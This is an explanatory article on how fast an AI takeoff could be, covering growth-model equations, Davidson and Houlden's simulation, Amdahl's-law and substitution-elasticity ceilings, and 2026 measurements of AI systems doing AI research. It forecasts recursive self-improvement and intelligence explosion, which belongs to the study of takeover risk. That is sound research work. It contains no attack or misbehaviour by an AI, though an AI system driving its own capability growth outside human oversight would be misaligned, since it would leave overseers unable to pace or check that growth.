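# Upper and lower bounds on the speed of AI takeoff

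## What takeoff speed means and what a bound on it can show

AI takeoff is the period in which AI progress speeds up because AI systems do more and more of AI research. Researchers usually measure takeoff speed as the number of years of progress, at recent rates, made in one calendar year, so a speed of 10 means a decade of progress in a year. Nobody has observed a complete takeoff, so estimates of its speed rely on growth models, historical data, forecasts and measurements of what AI already adds to research. Some estimates are upper bounds, some are lower bounds, and some give only a likely value.

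The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity (*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, 1965). Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The argument implies a feedback loop but doesn't establish how fast it would run. Each cycle might take a week or ten years, and the improvements might grow or shrink from one machine to the next.

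In current accounts, the loop starts well before anything ultraintelligent exists. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce as they get better and faster at research, and that workforce then builds better AI systems, which enlarge it again. The paper concentrates on software, meaning algorithms, data and code, because a developer can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, while producing better chips, or more of them, takes years of manufacturing and construction. A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration that comes from better software alone, with the stock of chips held fixed.

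### How much AI research AI does in late 2026

AI systems already do a large part of the work, mostly the part that comes after a person has chosen a goal. *When AI builds itself*, by the AI company Anthropic, reports that its Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code the company merged by May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Chan and colleagues cite a stricter measure from Anthropic, the share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

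OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August, coding agents (AI systems that write and run code on their own) at the company ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. This figure measures running time, so the agents may not have done three times as much useful work as the people. By November, OpenAI's agents were finishing 46% of the delegated research tasks that take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

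People are still involved in AI research. They intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks on which OpenAI's agents succeeded, and OpenAI's staff set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Anthropic rated its Claude Fable 5.1 model much less capable than its human researchers and engineers.

### Speed, size and duration

How fast progress becomes, how far it goes before it stops, and how long it takes are separate questions. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives rough numbers for each.

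Forethought estimates that software could improve by about 12 orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion, before it meets physical limits. This is measured in effective compute, which counts both the computing power developers use to train AI systems, run them and carry out experiments, and the gains from more efficient software. Forethought puts the theoretical maximum speed at about 100 times the recent pace. Effective training compute would then double about every day instead of about every three months. But training a new leading model takes around three months, and the loop cannot run much faster than that until developers find ways to shorten or avoid the wait.

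Duration is the number of doublings divided by the rate of doubling. A trillionfold improvement is about 40 doublings, which take ten years at one every three months, or 40 days at one a day. An upper bound on speed therefore gives a lower bound on duration. If effective compute can never double faster than once a day, a trillionfold improvement must take at least 40 days.

The conversion works only for a fixed amount of progress. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software progress accelerates and then slows after about three orders of magnitude, or ten doublings. Those doublings could take just ten days at the same top speed. Such a takeoff would be shorter than the trillionfold one but no faster, and it would lead to a very different outcome.

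Speed changes during a takeoff, so a single number needs a date or a period attached. Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, given central estimates of how research effort turns into software progress and no other bottleneck. Their calculation covers nine doublings of software quality in 17 months. At the starting rate of one doubling every four and a half months, those nine would have taken about 40 months, so the average speed is about 2.4 times the starting rate, even though the speed at the end is more than 10 times the starting rate.

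Growth models can also help estimate the speed of takeoff without showing how far capability will rise. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines equations in which capability reaches infinity at a finite date, and doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. Something stops the real process first, but the equation may still fit a large part of the climb, much as exponential growth fits the early part of an S-shaped curve. It does not show where the plateau lies.

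### From a faster task to faster progress

Most of the figures in public debate measure speed on a task, researcher uplift, or the current research speed-up. These are earlier steps in a chain that ends with takeoff speed, the pace of progress after full automation, and a figure for one step does not give the figure for the next.

Speed on a task is how much sooner a given piece of work gets done. In one incident Anthropic describes, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the cause and confirmed a fix in about two hours, where the company would normally have expected two to three days of work. Assuming eight-hour days, Claude was 8 to 12 times faster, but this is a single incident that Anthropic chose to report.

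Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI raises one researcher's useful output. It is usually smaller than the speed-up on the tasks AI helps with most, because a job contains many kinds of work. Suppose a researcher spends half the week coding and half on everything else, and AI helps only with the coding. If each piece of code requires a fixed amount of other work, even instantaneous coding would at most double the researcher's output. The gain can be larger if extra code can replace some of the other work.

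Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, worked through this step using Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as before. A standard economic model calculates output by raising each input to the power of its share of working time and multiplying the results. If coding took half the time, eight times as much code would multiply output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Kwa settles on roughly 2.5 because AI probably helps less with the most important code.

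"Uplift" can mean several things. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes having all staff work X times faster from having X times as many staff, which is worth much less. A third measure is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. It differs from the other two because people with AI take on work they would otherwise have skipped. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median answer was that the company's Mythos Preview model let them produce about four times as much. Redwood Research's low-confidence guess was that this was equivalent to everyone working about 1.55 times as fast.

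The research speed-up is the factor by which AI raises the pace of AI progress as a whole. Redwood Research guesses that algorithmic progress varies as labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Researchers who worked four times faster with the same compute would then speed up algorithmic progress by 4^0.55, or about 2.15. Redwood Research also guesses that only about two thirds of AI progress comes from algorithms. The rest comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't speed up. The research speed-up is therefore ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓, or about 1.75. Redwood Research also finds labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would give about 1.3 and 2.1. With the central exponents, Kwa's 2.8 gives a research speed-up of about 1.5, so eight times as much code may have made AI progress only about 50% faster.

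One can also skip the earlier links and measure how fast the models improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, estimates that improvement on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the reasoning.

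Distinguishing higher output from faster research has practical consequences. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly due to AI automating research (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Anyone who treated the fourfold output in the March poll as a research speed-up would have concluded in the spring that the threshold had been crossed. In August, Anthropic's public position was still "not yet by a factor of 2", according to Brinsa (2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Cotra compares METR's November figures with the policy and concludes that the company has now crossed the threshold.

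Today's research speed-up is even weaker evidence about the pace of progress after full automation. It depends on how well people and AI systems work together, and the parts that people still do hold it back. Once AI systems do all the research, the size of the workforce will depend on compute and software instead. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's present compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while such companies now employ thousands. But new ideas get harder to find, experiments need compute, and long training runs take months. Software growth models are attempts to estimate the net effect. A research speed-up of 2 in 2026 sets neither an upper nor a lower bound on the later pace. It isn't a safe minimum because progress today also depends on a rapidly growing supply of chips, and that growth could slow.

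### Ceilings, floors and best estimates

A bound is a limit on the true speed that holds if the stated assumptions do. The true speed cannot exceed an upper bound, or ceiling, and cannot fall below a lower bound, or floor. A best estimate is the value, or distribution of values, that an author thinks most likely, and it is neither a ceiling nor a floor.

A car journey shows how a ceiling on speed works. A car with a top speed of 150 km/h needs at least two hours to travel 300 km. This calculation ignores traffic, bends and fuel stops, but they can only slow the car down, so two hours is still a minimum. A driver who has to arrive within ninety minutes will therefore be late, but the calculation can't show whether a driver with three hours will arrive on time.

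To get a lower bound on speed, suppose that a bus to the same town is about to leave and takes at most five hours, including delays. The traveller can always take the bus, and will choose the car only if it is quicker. The journey therefore takes at most five hours, so the average speed is at least 60 km/h. The traveller will be in time for a wedding in six hours, and might also make one in four hours by driving.

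To find an upper bound on takeoff speed, an analyst assumes conditions that favour speed, such as full automation of research and no regulatory delay. If takeoff still comes out slow, the analysis rules out a fast one. If it comes out fast, the analyst has shown only that nothing in the analysis excludes that speed, which is a much weaker result than a prediction. To find a lower bound, the analyst assumes conditions that slow takeoff down. A fast result then rules out a slow takeoff, and a slow result leaves the question open.

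An upper bound on takeoff speed must leave out nothing that could speed progress up, and a lower bound must leave out nothing that could slow it down. The inputs that remain must also err towards faster progress for an upper bound and slower progress for a lower bound. For example, a driver calculating the earliest possible arrival time must use the car's top speed, because a typical motorway speed would give a plausible arrival time but not the minimum.

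Few takeoff analyses give a clean upper or lower bound. A calculation that holds the stock of chips fixed leaves out better chips and more chips, both of which could speed progress up. Its result can be an upper bound on progress from software alone, but not on AI progress overall. Ord calls one family of models "something of a lower bound". In these models, AI systems improve only their own efficiency, so that more copies can run on the same chips. Developers could also make the systems more intelligent, and presumably would where it helped, so progress could be faster than the models predict. But the models also treat improvement as continuous, which leaves out the generation time, the time it takes for an AI system to help build its successor. Ord's paper is largely about how much that delay matters. Leaving it out can make the predicted takeoff too fast, so the models are a lower bound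 only with respect to the choice between efficiency and intelligence.

In estimating researcher uplift, Kwa assumes that AI gives no help outside coding, which lowers the estimate, and that a line of code today is worth the same as a line from before AI, which probably raises it. If AI-written code takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4-fold and the uplift to about 1.8 to 2.1. So 2.5 is a best estimate, and "over 2" means that the uplift is probably above 2.

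An uncertainty range around a best estimate does not set upper and lower bounds on the true value. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate of about 2, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. That range reflects how unsure METR is. The true value could still lie outside it, and an error common to all the benchmarks would shift the whole range.

We can also check an upper and a lower bound on the same quantity against each other. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one of the assumptions behind them is false. This doesn't follow if the bounds are on different quantities. For example, in April 2026 Anthropic estimated that AI had increased its overall pace of progress by well under a factor of 2, and in July Kwa estimated that researcher uplift at the company was above 2. Kwa points out that both can be true, because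 a research speed-up of 2 would require a researcher uplift of about 3.5.

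## Growth models that start from fully automated AI research

Most calculations of the pace of progress after full automation use an equation from growth economics that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Researchers who apply it to AI start from the point when AI systems can do all the work of AI research, hold the stock of chips fixed, and ask whether software progress then speeds up or slows down.

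Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that full automation doesn't guarantee acceleration. Automation creates a feedback loop, but progress still slows if the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the AI workforce.

### The growth equation

Let S be software efficiency, the amount of research work that AI systems can do with a given amount of compute, and let L be research labour. Software then improves at the rate

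dS/dt = δ × L^λ × S^(1−β)

The constant δ only sets the scale, while the exponent λ (lambda) sets the penalty for duplicated work. At λ = 1 there is no penalty, so doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress. At λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises the pace by a factor of 2^0.6, or about 1.5, because some of the new researchers repeat what others are doing.

The exponent β (beta) is the penalty for ideas getting harder to find. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, an easy gain that developers have already used up. Dividing both sides of the equation by S gives the proportional growth rate, g:

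g = δ × L^λ × S^(−β)

With a fixed workforce, each doubling of software divides the growth rate by 2^β. If β is 0.5, growth slows by about 29% per doubling, so steady progress needs a workforce that keeps growing.

Once AI systems do all the research, better software enlarges the workforce by itself. If each AI researcher needs half as much compute, the same chips can run twice as many. Labour is then compute multiplied by software efficiency, L = C × S, and substituting this into the growth rate gives

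g = δ × C^λ × S^(λ−β)

Since C is fixed, progress accelerates if the exponent λ − β is positive, because each improvement in software then raises the growth rate. If the exponent is negative, progress slows down. Equivalently, progress accelerates if the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, are above 1.

The ratio r also applies to research done by people. When the workforce grows at a constant rate, software can grow at a constant rate only if the extra labour exactly offsets the extra difficulty. This requires λ times the growth rate of labour to equal β times the growth rate of software, so software grows r times as fast as labour. Equivalently, r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Analysts can therefore estimate r from historical data, before AI has automated the research.

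Ord uses r for a different quantity, the exponent on S in the fully automated equation, 1 + λ − β. The "total elasticity" in Cunningham and colleagues' test for self-sustaining acceleration reduces to the same expression here. Ord's r and the ratio λ/β both equal 1 when λ = β, but otherwise they usually differ. For example, when λ = 1 and β = 0.5, Ord's r is 1.5 and the ratio is 2. The published estimates that Tadepalli compares are all estimates of λ/β.

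### How r changes the doubling time

Each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. In terms of r, this factor is 2^(λ(1/r − 1)). With λ = 1, it is about 0.89 at r = 1.2, 0.71 at r = 2, and 1.19 at r = 0.8.

Small differences add up over many doublings. The table shows how long ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, would take if the first took one month and r stayed constant.

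| r | Each doubling relative to the last (λ = 1) | Ten doublings (λ = 1) | Each doubling relative to the last (λ = 0.3) | Ten doublings (λ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 24.6 months | 1.05 | 12.8 months |
| 1 | 1 | 10 months | 1 | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 months | 0.97 | 8.6 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 months | 0.90 | 6.5 months |

r determines whether progress accelerates, but both r and λ affect how strongly it does. With a heavy penalty for duplicated work, even r = 2 makes each doubling only 10% shorter than the one before.

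Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the two outcomes with an imaginary AI system that writes one research paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, or two months. The same chips can then run two copies of the system. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two copies need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four copies need four and a half months. Progress slows because the number of papers needed triples each time, while the number of copies only doubles.

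If each doubling instead requires only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.125 months and so on. The equation's r is about 0.63 in the first case and 1.7 in the second.

The times in the second case add up to eight months, so efficiency in the model becomes infinite eight months after automation. This result depends on the choice of equation. Ord shows that if the rate of improvement were proportional to S × log(S), growth would be faster than exponential but would not reach infinity in finite time.

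Progress can also be fast when r is below 1. In one of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling after automation takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows throughout, but software still improves about thirtyfold in under a year. Takeoff speed therefore depends on how fast progress is at the start as well as on whether it accelerates.

### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

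In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) use the equation to make a forecast that starts when an AI company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person.

Their version of the equation also includes E, the compute that researchers use for experiments. Research input is L^α × E^(1−α), where α is the weight on labour. They hold E fixed and set α at 0.5. The exponent on labour is then λα instead of λ, so labour has less effect than in the basic model. With central values of λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, this exponent is 0.3 and r is 0.3/0.25, or 1.2. The acceleration is therefore as gentle as in the last two columns of the table.

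The first input to the simulation is the initial speed-up, meaning how much faster software progress becomes than it was in 2020–2024. Thirty times as many researchers would multiply the pace by 30^0.3, or about 2.8. Thinking 30 times as fast should multiply it by more, 30^0.5 or about 5.5, because it doesn't create more duplicated work. Together they give a speed-up of about 15. Surveys of AI researchers gave figures between 10 and 28. Davidson and Houlden choose a lower figure, a median of 8 with a range of 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems will already have made some of the easier improvements.

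They use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, with a median of 1.2, based on adjusting a historical estimate in both directions. They give about a 60% chance that r starts above 1. They also vary the exponent on labour from 0.15 to 0.6.

The remaining input is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first fully automated AI researchers takes 10^28 calculations, and they estimate that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24. Allowing for uncertainty in both figures, AI training might become 2 to 6 orders of magnitude more efficient before it matched human learning. They guess that better data and learning algorithms could add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, for a total of 6 to 16. Effective compute for training has recently grown about tenfold a year, so the total equals 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates.

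Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, counting gains in capability as well as efficiency. An eightfold initial speed-up cuts this to about 11 days. After each doubling, the simulation calculates the length of the next one from the formula and reduces r by a fixed amount, chosen so that r reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it falls to 1 a sixth of the way to the limit, and progress slows from then on.

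They run the simulation many times with inputs drawn at random from the ranges. To convert the results into years of overall AI progress, they assume that software and compute have each provided half of recent progress, so six years of software progress count as three years of AI progress.

The simulation gives about a 60% chance of more than three years of progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years of progress. The chances of the same gains within four months are about 40% and 10%. Three years is about the time between GPT-2 and the first version of ChatGPT, and three years of progress corresponds to a thousandfold increase in effective compute.

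These results depend heavily on the assumed initial speed-up. To fit three years of overall progress into one, software must improve, on average, six times as fast as it has recently. Fitting in ten years requires twenty times the recent pace. In Davidson and Houlden's input range, the initial speed-up is above 6 about 60% of the time and above 20 about 17% of the time. These percentages are close to the simulation's results before rounding, which are 57% for three years of progress and 18% for ten. Acceleration makes a large difference in some runs, but the runs in which progress slows seem to roughly offset it. Doubts about the initial speed-up are therefore a reason to doubt the headline figures, even if the estimate of r is right.

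Davidson and Houlden also test two changes to the model. In one, developers must use some of their software gains to shorten training runs as progress speeds up. This barely changes the results. In the other, AI's contribution grows over five years instead of arriving all at once. The chance of more than ten years of progress within a year rises to 32%, presumably because this version starts earlier, with higher values of r and more room for improvement. The chance of more than three years of progress within a year hardly changes.

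### Assumptions that push the estimate up

The simulation starts with AI systems that can do every part of AI research, so its 60% chance of such a fast takeoff is conditional on reaching that point. Someone who gave full automation a 50% chance by 2030 could not use the model to claim a 60% chance of such a takeoff by then.

Tadepalli's model does not start from full automation. People always do some share of the tasks, and progress accelerates only if AI systems become more efficient quickly enough at the tasks they can do and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks quickly enough. Otherwise, the remaining human work limits overall progress. Models that start from full automation assume the second condition. Across Tadepalli's simulations, the first condition holds in 56% of runs and both hold in 49%. Tadepalli cautions that these percentages are not probabilities of a software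 intelligence explosion, but they suggest that assuming full automation makes a modest difference under these inputs.

Tadepalli also objects to treating research labour as a single quantity. If enough weak researchers could always replace a strong one, some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. To the extent that extra copies of an AI system cannot make up for missing ability, a model that assumes they can predicts progress that is too fast.

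Another problem is that the exponent λ sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, though it does make each extra one less useful. Even at λ = 0.6, and ignoring experiments, a million times as many researchers would make progress about 4,000 times as fast. Trammell (2026) finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements in sequence.

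Trammell adds a limit that depends on the tools for dividing and coordinating research. If those tools improve as quickly as the AI workforce grows, the standard result still holds. If they improve more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology as a whole, an explosion still happens, but later. If they improve more slowly than both, full automation might raise the growth rate once without causing continued acceleration. An r above 1 is therefore not enough to show that progress will keep speeding up. Researchers have barely studied how fast these tools improve.

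Generation time, which continuous models ignore, has a similar effect. Ord thinks progress could plausibly accelerate while the loop gets shorter, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once the loop can't get any shorter. Davidson and Houlden partly allow for training time and experimental compute, but stronger limits on either would reduce their estimate. They also assume that nobody pauses to understand new systems, make them safe or assess legal risks.

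### Assumptions that push the estimate down

Davidson and Houlden call their assumption of fixed compute conservative. With their central values, doubling the compute for both AI researchers and experiments would make software progress about 50% faster (a factor of 2^0.6). Larger training runs would also improve the models directly. Since Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to compute, continued compute growth at recent rates would directly add about half a year of progress per calendar year.

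Over a longer period, AI systems could also help produce the compute. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, consider what happens if AI systems design better chips and robots build more of them. Each feedback loop has its own value of r, and the values add up. Leaving aside human delays, they put the chance that progress accelerates at about 50% with software alone, 75% with chip design as well, and 90% with chip production too. The extra loops probably affect how long an acceleration lasts more than its first few months, since new factories take time to build.

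Some models also leave out improvements in capability. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes feedback through hardware and the wider economy. In its simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. But it measures AI progress by computational efficiency, and developers could also make AI systems more intelligent. This is why Ord, with this example in mind, calls such models "something of a lower bound".

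Davidson and Houlden's main estimate already includes gains in capability, so Ord's reasoning does not apply to it. They count an improvement as a doubling of software if it speeds up research as much as running twice as many copies would. They judge, from small machine learning experiments and studies of human productivity, that using a doubling of training efficiency to build a more capable model speeds up research about as much as doubling the number of copies twice. This step doubles their estimate of r before they make other adjustments. Treating their result as a floor because it supposedly ignores capability would therefore count the same gains twice.

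The simulation leaves out some other advantages of AI researchers. Trammell notes that they won't leave to found rival companies, and that developers might eventually make AI researchers' thinking more varied than that of human colleagues. At present they think much more alike than humans do, which limits how much a large team of them can achieve.

### Why the result is a best estimate

Davidson and Houlden's result is neither an upper nor a lower bound on takeoff speed. Bottlenecks they leave out could make the true speed lower, growth in compute could make it higher, and nobody has shown which effect is larger. Some assumptions could be wrong in either direction, including the distance to the limits of software and the steady fall in r on the way there. Each doubling of effective compute could also add more or less capability than it did in the past.

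The "lower bound" and "upper bound" that the paper gives for each input are only the smallest and largest values the simulation uses. An initial speed-up of 40 would fall outside the range without contradicting the growth equation.

Davidson and Houlden conclude that progress averaged over a year won't be 30 times faster without a major change in how AI works, which is the closest they come to an upper bound. This follows almost directly from the assumed limit on software. If at most 16 years of progress remain, software cannot provide 30 years of it in one year, whatever the values of r and the initial speed-up. The conclusion is therefore only as reliable as the estimate of the limit, which they call especially uncertain and partly guesswork.

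Davidson and Houlden describe their model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and their best guess, and say its results should be given to at most one significant figure. The model represents AI capability as a single number and does not model how AI systems improve software. It also assumes smooth trends, so it leaves out the possibility that a breakthrough opens up new kinds of progress, or that current methods stop working soon after full automation. They therefore expect their simulation to underestimate the chances of both very fast and very slow takeoffs.

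## Ceilings on speed from compute, human tasks and training time

A forecast of takeoff speed needs a likely value for every input to AI research, but an upper bound can be calculated from just one. The bound is the speed research could reach if that input stayed at its real level and every other input were unlimited. Extra labour or compute can sit idle, so it never slows research down, and the true speed therefore cannot exceed this bound.

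Cunningham and colleagues list five inputs that could hold AI research back: human labour, compute for experiments, compute for running AI researchers, compute for training new models, and data. Training also takes time, however much compute a developer has. The more easily abundant inputs can substitute for a scarce one, the less the scarce one limits speed.

### Amdahl's law and the elasticity of substitution

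The simplest ceiling comes from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer architecture. If a fraction f of a job becomes S times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes 1/(1 − f + f/S) times as fast. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) applies the rule to science, where making 40% of the work 90 times as fast makes the whole only about 65% faster. As S grows, the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − f), so automating 90% of a job can make it at most 10 times as fast.

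The law assumes that each result still needs the same amount of slow work, and Duraisamy calls the analysis simplistic partly for this reason. For example, a research team that can write code with almost no effort could build automatic checks and spend less time reviewing results by hand. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, finds that AI's effect on a research field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Amdahl's law represents the first two as f and S, but it assumes the strongest possible bottlenecks.

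Economists describe that strength with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a lack of another. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of compute to labour by σ%. The usual formula for research input R, with compute K and labour L, is

R = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

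The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of compute. At σ = 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, so the scarcest one limits the speed, as in Amdahl's law. At σ = 1, the formula becomes K^a × L^(1−a). Davidson and Houlden's simulation uses this form to combine labour and experiments, so enough labour can produce any speed in it, though each extra researcher adds less than the last.

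A ceiling exists only when σ is below 1. In that case ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks to zero as L grows without limit, and the compute term alone determines R. When σ is 1 or more, unlimited labour gives unlimited research input, however little compute there is.

### Tasks that only people can do

Tadepalli's model gives a formula for the ceiling that human labour sets on speed if people always keep some share of the work. In the model, AI research consists of many tasks, weighted by the human time they take. AI can do a share α of them, and L human researchers have to do the rest. Tadepalli combines the tasks with an elasticity of substitution below 1, so too little work on one task holds back the research as a whole.

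If r(i) is the work that goes into task i, research capacity R is the sum of r(i)^((σ−1)/σ) over all tasks, raised to the power σ/(σ−1). The ceiling follows in three steps:

1. Let the compute for running AI researchers become unlimited. The work on each automated task then grows without limit. Since the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, these tasks drop out of the sum.
2. Move all the people to the remaining tasks. The best arrangement spreads them evenly, so each task gets L/(1 − α). The sum is now (1 − α) × [L/(1 − α)]^((σ−1)/σ).
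3. Raise this to the power σ/(σ−1). The result is the maximum research capacity, L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)).

With no automation, capacity is L, so automation can multiply human capacity by at most (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)). At σ = 0, this limit is 1/(1 − α), as in Amdahl's law, and the gain comes from moving people out of automated tasks and into the others. When σ is above zero, the limit is higher because abundant automated work also partly makes up for scarce human work.

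| Share of tasks automated (α) | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 | σ = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 5.9 | 59 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 366 | about 760,000 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | about 134,000 | about 580 billion |

Tadepalli uses a central value of 0.61 for σ and a range of 0 to 0.83, based mainly on models of automation in the wider economy. Across that range, the ceiling at 90% automation runs from 10 times human capacity, which would be an important constraint on takeoff, to about 760,000 times, which would make no practical difference.

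The formula gives a ceiling on research capacity, but progress may speed up by less than capacity grows. In the growth equation, the pace of progress is proportional to capacity raised to the power λ, which accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 0.6, 366 times the capacity gives about 35 times the pace that people alone could manage with the same software. Since λ is at most 1 in Tadepalli's model, the ceiling on capacity is also a ceiling on the speed-up.

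Capacity comes near the ceiling set by human tasks only if there is far more AI labour than human labour. Tadepalli also proves that capacity can't exceed the combined supply of human and AI labour. Suppose AI has automated 90% of tasks and supplies 99 times as much labour as people do. The combined supply then limits capacity to 100 times the human level, and at σ = 0.61 the human tasks limit it to 366 times. The model's result is about 68 times. It is below both ceilings because the first ignores the shortage of human labour for the remaining tasks and the second ignores the limited supply of AI labour.

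Using Anthropic's August figure, 26% of research and development completed with only high-level supervision, as the value of α would be a mistake, because the model treats each task as either fully open to AI or closed to it. When AI helps a person finish a task sooner, that person can do more work in the same time, which raises the ceiling without changing α. Setting α to 26% leaves out this effect and gives a ceiling of 1.35 at σ = 0 and about 2.2 at σ = 0.61.

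The ceiling also rises as AI takes over more tasks, and it disappears at full automation. It therefore limits the pace only until then, whereas Davidson and Houlden simulate the period afterwards.

### Compute for experiments

Experiments still need compute after AI systems have taken over all the human work. Tadepalli's model counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, so its ceiling could be far above the speed that experiments allow.

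Davidson has used the formula for R above to ask how fast software could improve with unlimited labour and a fixed stock of compute. If both inputs start at 1, R also starts at 1 and rises towards a^(1/ρ) as labour becomes unlimited. With equal weights (a = 0.5), this ceiling is 32 times the starting level at ρ = −0.2 (σ = 0.83) and about 5.7 times at ρ = −0.4 (σ = 0.71). A modest drop in the elasticity therefore lowers the ceiling by more than 80%.

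Compute's weight matters about as much. At ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is about 410 if the weight is 0.3 and about 6 if it is 0.7. At the starting point, the weight equals compute's share of research spending, so developers could calculate it from their accounts, but they publish very little of the necessary data.

Davidson doubts that the low ceilings apply to AI research. Economists estimate σ from moderate changes in the balance between labour and capital, while full automation could multiply research labour by thousands or more, far outside the range of the data. AI systems could also become better researchers than people, and so learn more from each experiment. Chan and colleagues add that developers could extrapolate better from small experiments, make experiments more efficient through better software, switch to methods that need less compute, or find some improvements without experiments.

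These replies are plausible, but they don't include an estimate of σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure it directly for AI research. They gathered 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Their method assumes that companies choose the cheapest mix of compute and staff for the research they want to do, so σ can be estimated from how that mix changes as prices change.

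In their first model, research compute is a quantity of calculations. Calculations became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, but the companies increased their compute per employee so much that compute's share of spending still grew. Companies behave this way when one input can easily replace another, and the estimate of σ is 2.58. At that value, limited compute would not cap what unlimited labour could do.

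The second model counts experiments near the scale of the largest training runs. A method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers have to test it near full size. Each calculation became cheaper, but the largest training runs grew so fast that the price of a near-full-size experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still shifted spending from wages towards compute, which means they couldn't easily replace these experiments with labour. The estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra labour without extra experiments would add nothing.

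The two models define the compute input differently, so they lead to opposite interpretations of the same change in spending. The price of that input fell under the first model's definition and rose under the second's.

More efficient algorithms don't remove the shortage in the second model. The number of near-full-size experiments is research compute divided by the compute for one large training run. Better algorithms increase both effective quantities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. Better extrapolation from small experiments to large ones would help. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full-size one, the same compute allows a thousand times as many useful experiments. A fixed advantage of this kind doesn't change Whitfill and Wu's estimate of σ, but if AI researchers kept improving at extrapolation, the supply of useful experiments would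 grow even with fixed compute.

Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu's only figure for the split between research and training compute was a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They applied this ratio to every company and year, so the number of near-full-size experiments never changes in their data, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The staff numbers include people who don't do research, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and similar sources.

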